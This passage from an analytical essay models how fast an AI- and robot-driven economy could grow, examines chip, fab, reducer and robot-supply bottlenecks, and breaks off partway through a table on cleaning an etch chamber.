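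The second route starts from how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that built the robot. If robots must also build new factories quickly, the estimate rises to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour for design and management lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this route less weight, and elsewhere in the note they say the first doublings might take a few years.

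These estimates are not independent of Binder's. Forethought thanks Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first route, and Binder's series builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the details of the 398-industry table, but it is little evidence against mistakes that both methods share, such as treating all machinery as interchangeable.

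### Are chips a hidden bottleneck?

When Binder posted the first part of his series on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the main obstacle to doubling physical capital might be doubling production of the most advanced chips, which could be hard to do every year with current technology. Chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, so more money might not speed it up enough, and the shortage might only appear after several doublings. The commenter still expected fairly fast growth overall. Another reader suggested separating the most advanced chips, which need EUV scanners, from older kinds that would be much easier to scale up.

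Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up too small a share of the capital to matter much, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times with a larger chip sector. He added that he had not looked into the question in detail, and that his data might hide a chip bottleneck inside a broader industry. He also said that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumed could slow growth a lot, though he didn't expect them to stay that high for long.

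The argument about lead times is correct for an economy growing steadily. If the economy doubles every year and fabs take two years to start operating, builders must always be starting four times as much fab capacity as they are finishing. That ties up a lot of capital, but the economy can sustain it if fabs are a small part of the economy.

The cost depends partly on how much capital fabs need, and the data on this are weak. The statistics on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so Binder gives every detailed industry the average for its group. The group that includes chipmakers also includes companies that assemble computers and make instruments. These companies need far less equipment per dollar of sales than a fab does, so the average almost certainly understates what a fab needs.

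The error is smaller than it looks because the group's total is still right. Assigning too little capital to fabs means assigning too much to computer assembly, and these errors cancel as long as the economy buys chips and computers in the usual proportions. They won't cancel if it needs more chips relative to other electronics, which is likely because chips make up about half the capital of an AI data centre.

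A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of all capital that the model assigns to chipmaking. Suppose chipmaking really needs *k* times as much, and its capital takes *L* years longer to come into use than Binder assumes. If growth would otherwise be 0.59 a year, it becomes the *g* that satisfies

*g* (1 − *s* + *s k* e^(*gL*)) = 0.59

The table uses an extra delay of two years.

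| Chipmaking's share of capital in the model | Capital needs as modelled | Three times the modelled needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.57 a year (doubling in 1.2 years) | 0.51 a year (1.3 years) |
| 5% | 0.54 a year (1.3 years) | 0.45 a year (1.5 years) |
| 10% | 0.50 a year (1.4 years) | 0.38 a year (1.8 years) |

The factor of three is a guess, and the formula ignores wear on the extra equipment. A share of 10% is probably too high, since all electronics make up only 6.4% of output in the fast-growing mix. Even in the table's worst case, the economy doubles in under two years, so Binder's reply holds despite the problem with his data. Chipmaking would have to be both much more expensive and much slower than he assumes to change the overall conclusion.

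He has since tested delays in more detail in Part 3, which gives each industry its own construction time and adds a commissioning period for fabs and a production time for chips. Growth is 0.68 a year, against 0.63 in a similar case with only two kinds of delay. But the 0.68 assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and shortens most physical ones. For instance, the time a wafer takes to go through the fab falls from 90 days to 30. For a chip with 80 mask layers, that is about nine hours per layer, down from more than a day now. This might be possible if wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for a free tool, but it would be difficult if they spend most of it being processed.

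Some of the delay may also come from learning to make working chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that thousands of manufacturing steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand. Even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to find out why some chips fail, and each round takes weeks or months. If every new fab copied an existing one, most of this learning would carry over. There would be more to learn if robots replaced the technicians or the tools were redesigned.

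The data has a larger gap, which averages and delays do not capture. Binder uses American figures and assumes that the economy makes everything itself, but TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch. His model treats imported chips as though an average American electronics company had made them with 2017 methods, so it contains almost no information about what it would take to copy a leading-edge fab or a scanner factory.

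### How slow chipmaking would have to be

The von Neumann equation also gives a simple test for a single industry. Each diagonal entry of *M* is an industry's payback time, *T*, which is how long a given amount of its capacity must run to make all of the industry's own product used in building the same amount of new capacity. This includes product used in the parts and materials, but not in the machines that make them.

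The whole economy can't grow faster than 1/*T* for any industry in it, because *v* = *gMv* and *M* has no negative entries, so each industry's output must be at least *gT* times itself. In the metal and machinery example, both payback times are 1.25 years, which caps growth at 0.8 a year, above the actual rate of 0.40. The test gives only an upper limit because it includes one loop and leaves out all the others.

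Suppose a $20 billion fab produces $10 billion of chips a year, and the tools and other equipment inside it contain $1 billion of chips. The last two numbers are invented for illustration. The fab would then produce chips worth as much as those it contains in a tenth of a year, about five weeks. Chip supply would therefore limit growth to a rate of 10 per year, far above any growth rate considered here. Fabs are expensive mainly because of their tools and buildings, which contain relatively few chips.

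The limit is tighter if the chips have to go into the equipment *L* years before the fab starts work. The growth rate *g* must then satisfy *g T* e^(*gL*) ≤ 1. With a payback time *T* of five weeks, the delay would have to reach almost five years before this limit fell below Binder's 0.59 a year. With a payback time of six months, a delay of just over two years would be enough.

If machines can make everything a fab needs, slow chipmaking alone is unlikely to prevent doublings every year or two. Whether machines can do this matters more than any of the numbers. The model lists every input each industry needs and assumes that other automated industries can supply them all. If no automated plant can make EUV scanners, an economy that needs them has no positive von Neumann growth rate, because it can't replace the ones that wear out. Its supply of leading-edge chips then depends on scanners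 from human-operated plants.

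## How today's factories limit the first years of growth

An economy can grow at 0.59 a year only if builders, metalworks and machinery makers already produce a large share of its output. Today's economy mostly produces services and consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, at 0.6% of American output today and 6.7% in the fastest-growing mix. The share of fabricated metal products would have to rise from 1.0% to 6.4%, and that of machinery by even more. Even if robots can do every job, the economy can't grow at its top speed until existing factories have made the missing machines.

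### Fast growth from a small base

In the example with only a metal industry and a machinery industry, the economy made $100 billion of machinery a year, of which $15 billion was left for new capacity after replacements and consumption. If robots take over all the work but consumers keep getting exactly what they got before, there is at first still only $15 billion a year for new capacity, or 5% of the existing stock of machines, because nobody has yet built the factories to make more.

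The owners invest that $15 billion where it adds most to growth. Raising machinery output by $1 a year requires $1 of new machines in the machinery industry and another $1 in the metal industry, which has to supply more metal. The $15 billion therefore raises yearly machinery output by $7.5 billion. A tenth of the new machines wear out each year, and replacing them takes $1.5 billion of that output, so the amount available for investment rises by $6 billion, or 40%.

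Investment grows at the full von Neumann rate of 0.40 a year from the first day, but it starts from a small base, so machinery output takes 4.6 years to double. The next doubling takes 2.5 years and the one after that 2.0, as the doubling time approaches its steady value of 1.7 years.

### A simple model of the start

Binder uses the same idea to estimate the delay for a whole economy. Let *Y* be the yearly output of the existing economy, which he treats as constant. Investors divert a share *s* of it to the autonomous sector each year as seed investment. The autonomous sector has capital *K*, reinvests everything it makes, and grows at the von Neumann rate *g*. Its capital then increases by

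d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K*(*t*) = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the autonomous sector produces as much as the existing economy. If it takes *k* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when *K* reaches *kY*, after

*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g* years.

About 18% of American GDP goes into private investment, and about 13% into physical things such as buildings, equipment and housing. Binder takes 13% as a rough upper limit for *s* because most of the remaining output is consumer goods and services that an autonomous sector couldn't use. The table shows *T* in years for *k* = 3, roughly the American ratio.

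| Share of output diverted | *g* = 0.30 | *g* = 0.59 | *g* = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.7 | 8.0 |

The size of the seed has little effect on how long the first doubling takes. At a growth rate of 0.59, shrinking the seed by a factor of 130, from 13% to 0.1%, makes the first doubling take less than three times as long, because a smaller sector needs only a few more doublings of its own to catch up.

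Binder's rounded answers are about five years for a 13% share and about twelve for 0.1%. The table's 4.5 and 12.7 years are close, though no value of *k* gives exactly five and twelve at a growth rate *g* of 0.59. Starting from the smaller share adds roughly ln(130)/*g*, or a little over eight years, almost regardless of *k*, while Binder's answers are seven years apart. Rounding probably explains most of the difference.

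Two of the model's simplifications matter more, and they work in opposite directions. The first is setting *k*, the ratio of capital to annual output, at 3. That value describes an economy full of houses and shops, which produce little for their cost. An autonomous sector that grows by reinvesting its net output must produce *gK* a year, and with *g* at 0.59 this is nearly twice the *K*/3 that the model assumes. Using *k* = 1/*g* instead shortens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 3.7.

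The second is the assumption that the existing economy carries on unchanged while it gives up 13% of its output. As Binder points out, most investment today replaces things that have worn out. If investors diverted all of it, the old factories, roads and power stations would gradually decay. A share of 5% might be more sustainable, and in the table that adds about a year and a half.

### When the sector outgrows its seed

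The equation also shows how soon the autonomous sector would become its own main supplier. Binder doesn't calculate this, but it follows from his model. The sector's own additions to its capital are *gK*, which equals *sY*(e^(*gt*) − 1). They match the seed investment *sY* when e^(*gt*) reaches 2, so the crossover comes at

*t* = ln 2/*g*

At a growth rate of 0.59, that is about 1.2 years. The share *s* cancels out, so a sector that gets 0.1% of the economy's output reaches this point as soon as one that gets 13%, although it is far smaller at that point. After about 2.1 years, the sector has made more than half of its capital itself.

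The real crossover would come later than modeled, because in the model, seed investment starts producing immediately. Real factories couldn't add anything until the first ones were finished, and a fab takes years to build.

The crossover is also measured in dollars, so we can't use it to tell when the sector could manage on its own. The model assumes full closure. Suppose instead that special machines that only human-operated plants can make must account for 0.1% of the value of all new capital, and that those plants can supply at most 0.1% of *Y* worth of these machines a year. The autonomous sector can then add no more than *Y* of capital a year, however many robots it has.

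With a 13% seed, the sector reaches this limit after about three and a half years. From then on its capital grows by the same amount each year. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the special machines needed as replacements.

| | Full closure | One input missing |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of total output | 4.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Second doubling | 1.8 years | 6.0 years |
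| Third doubling | 1.4 years | 12.0 years |

The missing machine adds only about five months to the first doubling, but it makes the second more than three times as long. An economy could therefore grow quickly for several years before running short of scanners or some other essential machine, so fast early growth would be little evidence that it will avoid a shortage. The limit would come later if the human-operated plants expanded in the meantime or robots learned to make the machine.

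### Following 71 industries

The simple model treats all investment as alike, so it can't show which industries limit the growth of the others. Binder therefore built a fuller model that divides the American economy into 71 industries. A model built on the 398-industry table used for the steady growth rate would have taken too long to solve.

In this model, an imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry should produce and where to build new capacity. Using the symbols from the earlier equation, with *κ* for the list of each industry's capacity, the planner must obey two rules:

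*x* ≤ *κ*

*B* (d*κ*/d*t*) ≤ *x* − *Ax* − *Dκ* − *c*

The first rule is that no industry can produce more than its installed plant allows. The second is that new capacity must be built from the output left after materials, replacements and consumption. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels, and the planner may leave a plant idle if its products aren't useful.

The planner's final goal hardly affects what to build first. Given enough time, the quickest way to get a large amount of almost any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switch to that product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the way drivers on a long journey go out of their way to use a fast road.

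Machinery and primary metals double within months because they are a small part of today's economy, so a modest share of its resources can enlarge them quickly. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce. Since everything uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single guide to the size of the whole economy. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each multiple of their present output.

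| Utilities output | Free labour, plants run as now | With robots and computing, plants run as now | With robots and computing, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computing makes little difference, as in the steady-growth estimates, but running plants for more hours makes a large difference. In the middle column, the three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. The model's top growth rate in that case is 0.53 a year, which doubles the economy in 1.3 years. The third doubling is almost that fast, so the economy has nearly finished changing its mix by then.

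These results are for power stations like those of 2017. Binder expects that, at today's costs, switching from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the steady doubling time closer to two years than to one. If the switch happened during the first few years, electricity would probably take longer to double than the table shows.

### Why a short delay costs so much

In the model so far, new factories start work as soon as someone pays for them. When Binder adds a half-year delay to every industry, the time utilities take to double for the first time rises from 2.4 years to 4.1. With a one-year delay it rises to 5.6 years, more than three years longer than with no delay.

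Delays accumulate because the economy can't build all its new power stations straight away. It first has to expand the industries that make machinery and metals, then use their output to expand them again, before turning to power stations. Each round has to wait for the one before. Delays also lower the growth rate the economy eventually reaches, so later doublings are slower too.

Binder thinks a robot workforce could cut the average delay to between 0.3 and 0.5 years, assuming half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment. Today, the fastest large industrial projects take about six months from groundbreaking to operation, and most factories take one to two years. Early projects are the least likely to reach the faster times, because the builders would still be learning to use robots. On the other hand, the model starts with no projects under way, but in reality some factories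 and power stations would already be half built.

Order backlogs add another delay. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers can wait years for one because so many orders are ahead of theirs. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves this waiting time out of its delays, which makes sense for steady growth, where the industry would have grown to match demand. At the start, however, today's plants can't meet even existing demand, so an autonomous sector would have to join the queue or pay other buyers for their places.

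### How much people would have to save

The fastest results also require people to save much more than they do now. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder tries several limits on the share of GDP that can be invested, while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. For plants that run around the clock, the table gives the years until utilities double and, in brackets, the years until they quadruple.

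| Highest share invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth any further, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Below that level, the saving rate affects the second doubling more than the first. If people kept consuming 80% of output, the first doubling would take just under six years without delays, and probably about seven with a half-year delay.

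Binder forecasts that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two, which is close to the table's middle case, where half of GDP goes into investment. High returns on automated factories or a military race between countries might raise investment that far, but it would be a large change in a short time. Even with a 50% limit, investment would start lower, because the economy has to keep supplying today's consumers while it is still small.

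In a market economy, investors rather than a planner would direct this investment. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it. Human-operated capacity, used more intensively than it is today, would supply most of the autonomous sector's initial machines and factories.

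Salvaging old buildings and machines would speed up early growth only a little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. Binder let the planner scrap any of these assets and recover part of their value as building work, machinery or electronics. Even with unrealistically high recovery, the first doubling of utilities came only a few months sooner. People are still using most of these assets, and a house contains little that a factory needs. Letting households put off buying durable goods such as cars made almost no difference.

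### What the model can't show about fabs

The 71-industry model is a poor test of whether chips would be a bottleneck, because it describes chipmaking even less precisely than the steady-growth model does. Binder, posting as djbinder, gave his transition results from that model as a reason to doubt that chips would be a bottleneck.

The 71-industry table groups all computers and electronic products into one industry, so in the model the same capacity can make processors, laptops or measuring instruments. Chipmaking tools are in the machinery industry, along with farm equipment and air conditioners. When machinery output doubles within months, the model therefore treats the extra output as suitable for fabs, although a tractor factory can't make an etching tool, let alone an EUV scanner.

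Binder applies the same delay to every industry in most of these runs, and the longest delay in his table is one year, but a new fab takes two years or more to deliver usable chips. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production probably has the longest time lag of the feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own progress. A long delay in one industry would slow growth less than the same delay in every industry, and existing fabs could switch some of their output to chips for robots in the meantime. But if the new robots, machine tools and power stations all needed more chips than existing fabs could spare, they would have to wait for new fabs.

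Fabs already run day and night, so they would also miss most of the benefit of longer working hours. They would gain only indirectly, because their builders and suppliers could work faster.

Finally, the model assumes that robots are scarce at first but that each one can do any physical job as soon as it is built. In fabs, this includes the maintenance work that respondents to the Korean industry survey expected would take about eight years to automate. If robots learned some jobs later, people would have to keep doing those jobs until then, and the fabs would remain part of human-operated capacity for longer.

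*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States, gives a much more cautious forecast specifically for chips. It starts from an industry projection that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14% a year. In this forecast, an AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise growth to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year over the next two to three years. The increase would be limited partly by the time it takes to build fabs, make scanners and run test wafers. The engineer calls the size of the increase a guess.

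At 14% a year, capacity doubles in 5.3 years, and at the higher rates in 4.1 to 4.5. Utilities take about as long to double in Binder's middle case, so although the two forecasts measure different things, both allow roughly one doubling in the first four or five years. The engineer's forecast covers only a period in which most new chips would come from fabs that are already running or under construction, so almost any forecast for those years would show modest growth.

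The main disagreement is about the second doubling. In Binder's model, it takes about half as long as the first, because by then the economy has built the machinery industry it lacked at first. Growth in chip output could speed up in the same way only if the makers of chipmaking tools had expanded too, and they would have to start expanding well before the fabs that need their tools.

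## How quickly the first robots could be built

If AI suddenly became good enough to run robots on a building site, it would at first have few robots to run. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly output could rise after such an advance. They assumed that human engineers, managers and workers would still run the factories, so their estimates cover the period before robots build most robots.

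### Robot output today

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

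So far, humanoid output has nearly kept to the trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times Epoch's figure for 2025 and a doubling time of about seven months.

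Other counts differ a lot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives an estimate of 19,100 humanoid robots worldwide for the first half of 2026, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone in the same period.

Few of these robots do factory work. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13%, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working.

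Announced capacity is a poor guide to deliveries. The American company Agility's factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. It also has a $300 million order from one related party for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027.

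Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid in California in October 2026 without announcing an output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that customers will have to wait until late 2027 because of problems with the hands, durability and AI.

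Chinese companies are well ahead in output. The largest, AgiBot, built its 15,000th robot in June, according to Jungco's *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* (2026). It had reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### What a surge in demand could do

Robots that could do most manual work would attract far more buyers than today's do. To see how quickly factories might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand for complex goods. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after each surge began.

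| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small video-piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the factor by which output grew each year became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Output of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year, so a similar surge would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling output every five to seven months. Output of arms, drones and wheeled robots is growing more slowly, and Denain and Rivière expect it to double every 10 to 16 months after a surge.

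In one scenario, a surge in humanoid robot production begins at the end of 2027. The scenario assumes that output has by then reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, more slowly than before. Three years of faster growth would then bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

This method probably gives too high a figure for humanoids, because it multiplies a growth rate that comes largely from research labs and shows. If humanoid output grew as fast as American fighter production did during the war, it would reach 4.4 million a year. Robot makers also can't order car factories to make robots, whereas governments at war could order them to make tanks. But demand for robots that can replace workers might be much stronger than demand for any product in the table.

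### How long robot factories take to build

Robot factories are much quicker to build than fabs. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money, a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build, instead of the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

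By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, fewer than the number needed to build seven large fabs at 6,000 workers each. The floor-space estimate relies on Agility's production target, cut by 40%, but car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for robots.

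A new Chinese plant has a similar target. UBTECH opened a 14,000-square-metre factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, with an announced capacity of more than 10,000 walking and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is about 0.07 robots a year per square foot, compared with the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assume. The plant is supposed to finish a humanoid every ten minutes, but so far the only evidence for this pace is a simulation and the plant's very recent start-up. UBTECH delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

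Robots already help make robots in Liuzhou. UBTECH's wheeled robots unload pallets, pick parts, refill bins and carry material between workstations, and automatic screwdriving stations fit more than 2,000 fasteners. Tesla and another American company, Figure AI, also plan to use robots on their production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

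Using robots for final assembly would do little to speed up production, because assembly needs few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run all the plants needed for 10 million humanoids a year. If each robot did the work of four people by running nearly around the clock, 30,000 robots could replace 120,000 workers, and the plants would make that many robots in about a day. Robots would save more time by building factories and making parts.

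### The gears that limit output

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, while a knee or shoulder needs to turn slowly with a lot of force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns the joint at a hundredth of the motor's speed, with almost 100 times the force. The gears must also mesh with very little play. If a shoulder joint can slip by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by more than a millimetre.

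To find the limit for each part, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output by the number in each robot.

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

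Reducer supply therefore limits production to at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. The actual limit is lower because other machines also need reducers. Industrial robots accounted for 27% of spending on precision gearboxes in 2025, according to *Interact Analysis Examines Market Outlook for Gearboxes and Geared Motors* (Mou, 2026).

Mou also reports that only some humanoids use cycloidal gears, so these gears are less of a constraint than the table suggests. But planetary gears set the same limit. Even if any reducer could go in any joint, the 17 million made each year would supply only about 770,000 humanoids with 22 reducers each.

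Better hands could reduce the number of robots that can be built, because they could need more gears. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, Optimus has 50 actuators (motorised joints) in its hands and 28 in its body. If every finger joint needed a strain-wave gear from the same supply, 12 million gears would be enough for only about 190,000 robots. However, finger gears are much smaller than the others, so they would probably need their own production lines. Robots whose work can be done with simple grippers would avoid the problem.

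Factories can expand reducer production much more easily than chip production, because reducer parts need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. New methods may also help. The German supplier Schaeffler plans to start making strain-wave gears on a large scale in 2027, shaping them by forming the metal instead of cutting it away, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*.

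McKinsey is more worried about parts. It considers planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, an even tighter bottleneck than strain-wave gears. But Denain and Rivière estimate that factories already make enough of these screws that they could supply 1.5 million humanoids a year. McKinsey says parts makers are reluctant to build new production lines while orders are small. A surge in demand would change that, but it would do less to solve another problem McKinsey raises, the supply of rare-earth magnets for motors. China does about 90% of rare-earth processing and requires export licences.

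### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière account for both factories and parts, so their figures for humanoids are lower than past surges alone would suggest. The table gives yearly production rates at the end of 2030, again assuming that the surge begins at the end of 2027.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
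| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Much of 2028 would go into building factories, leaving only about two years for humanoid robot output to grow at full speed. Drone makers could increase production sooner because they can start in simple workshops, as they did in Ukraine.

Market forecasts that don't assume a sudden large improvement in robots' abilities are much lower. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000 humanoids to ship in 2030. Most of the difference comes from how much demand is expected, so the higher figures depend on robots becoming useful for most manual work by about the end of 2027.

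### How many robots a fab needs

A robot that runs nearly around the clock might work 8,000 hours a year. If robots were as productive per hour as human workers, the 30 to 40 million hours of work needed to build a large fab would take 3,750 to 5,000 robot-years. If charging and repairs limited each robot to 4,000 hours a year, the work would take twice as many robot-years.

Work was due to start on 18 fabs in 2025, according to Semiconductor Digest. The table shows how many robots it would take to build at that pace, and at ten times that pace, if every fab were large.

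| Productivity per hour | Robot-years per fab | Robots for 18 fabs a year | Robots for 180 fabs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 3,750–5,000 | 67,500–90,000 | 675,000–900,000 |
| Half | 7,500–10,000 | 135,000–180,000 | 1.35–1.8 million |
| A tenth | 37,500–50,000 | 675,000–900,000 | 6.75–9 million |

These figures may be too high. Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) estimates that a pair of leading-edge fabs will take just over 15 million hours of labor to build, about a quarter as much per fab. Intel counts only tradespeople on site, which may explain part of the gap. Smaller fabs would also need fewer robots.

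If they were as productive as human workers, the roughly 70,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 and 2026 would be just enough to build 18 large fabs a year. But many of them are small models for shows and research, and better AI would not make them strong enough to lift heavy pipes. Builders would need new robots, but even if production stayed at its late-2026 rate, one year's output of suitable robots could build 13 to 17 fabs a year.

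If robots were a tenth as productive as humans, building 18 fabs a year would take more of them than factories would make in ten years at the current pace. In Epoch's scenario, the supply of robots would become less of a constraint within a few years. If output grew steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 1.5 and 3 million at the end of 2030, factories would make two to three million humanoids over that period. Building 18 fabs a year would take 2% to 5% of them if they were as productive as humans, or 20% to 50% if they were a tenth as productive. Factories would make fewer humanoids by then if most of the growth came late, as Denain and Rivière expect.

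Robots' limited abilities are therefore likely to hold back robot-built fabs before a shortage of robots does, since today's robots can do very little of the work. Once robots could do the work about as well as people, a shortage might last a year or two at today's rate of fab building, or longer if the robots were slow or chipmakers wanted many more fabs.

### Who would get the first robots

Fab builders would also have to outbid other buyers. Suppose a robot works 24,000 hours over a three-year life. In a warehouse where it works as fast as a person earning $20 an hour, it saves $480,000 in wages. On a fab site where it works a tenth as fast, it saves $48,000, or $96,000 if the workers there earn twice as much. Leaving aside power and repairs, the warehouse could pay at least five times as much for the same robot.

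At the $30,000 price Binder assumes, both would buy robots. But McKinsey puts the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000 for a typical humanoid today, and Agility's order works out to $300,000 per robot, though that may include software and service. At $300,000, only the warehouse would buy. Early robots are therefore likely to go to simpler jobs, unless they are unusually good at construction.

A fab owner might still pay extra to finish sooner, because delays to a $20 billion project are expensive. Data centre owners have the same incentive, and SEMI says they already compete with fab owners for electricians. Robot makers may also keep some of their robots to expand their own factories.

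Fab builders could benefit from robots even if they bought none. If robots took over warehouse jobs, some warehouse workers could move into construction. They could start with the less skilled work, but training as an electrician takes years.

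## Whether robots can build fabs and maintain their tools

Most of the handwork left in chipmaking requires dexterity, the ability to handle objects of different shapes and stiffness while adjusting grip and force by sight and touch. Precision (how closely a robot can return to the same position), strength (how much it can lift or push) and reliability (how often it gets a job right) are easy to mistake for dexterity.

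A welding robot in a car factory is precise, strong and reliable, but it needs almost no dexterity because every car body arrives in the same place. A technician uses dexterity when they feel a bolt going in crooked, back it out and start again. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for over half a century, as Binder points out, yet fabs still rely on technicians for much of their maintenance.

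### Cleaning an etch chamber

An etch tool removes material from wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. Some of that material sticks to the chamber walls and can later flake off onto a wafer. Running the plasma with no wafer inside clears part of the build-up, but eventually someone has to open the chamber and scrub it, a job called a wet clean. The tool may run its plasma for hundreds of hours between wet cleans, according to Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning*.

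The table describes one wet clean. Most of the details come from *Best practices for chamber cleaning RIE/ICP/DRIE PPE* (Anquillare, 2024), by a scientist at a university cleanroom in New York. The steps for replacing parts and requalifying the chamber come from *Apparatus for servicing a plasma processing system with a robot* (Bailey, 2006), a patent application for a machine that would do this work.

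| Step | What happens | Touch, reach or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Purge | The pumps run for at least 20 minutes after any toxic process, and the software purges the chamber twice | None |
| Vent and open | The tool lets air in. A technician in a respirator and two pairs of gloves opens the chamber and lays foil over the lower part to catch debris | Reach |
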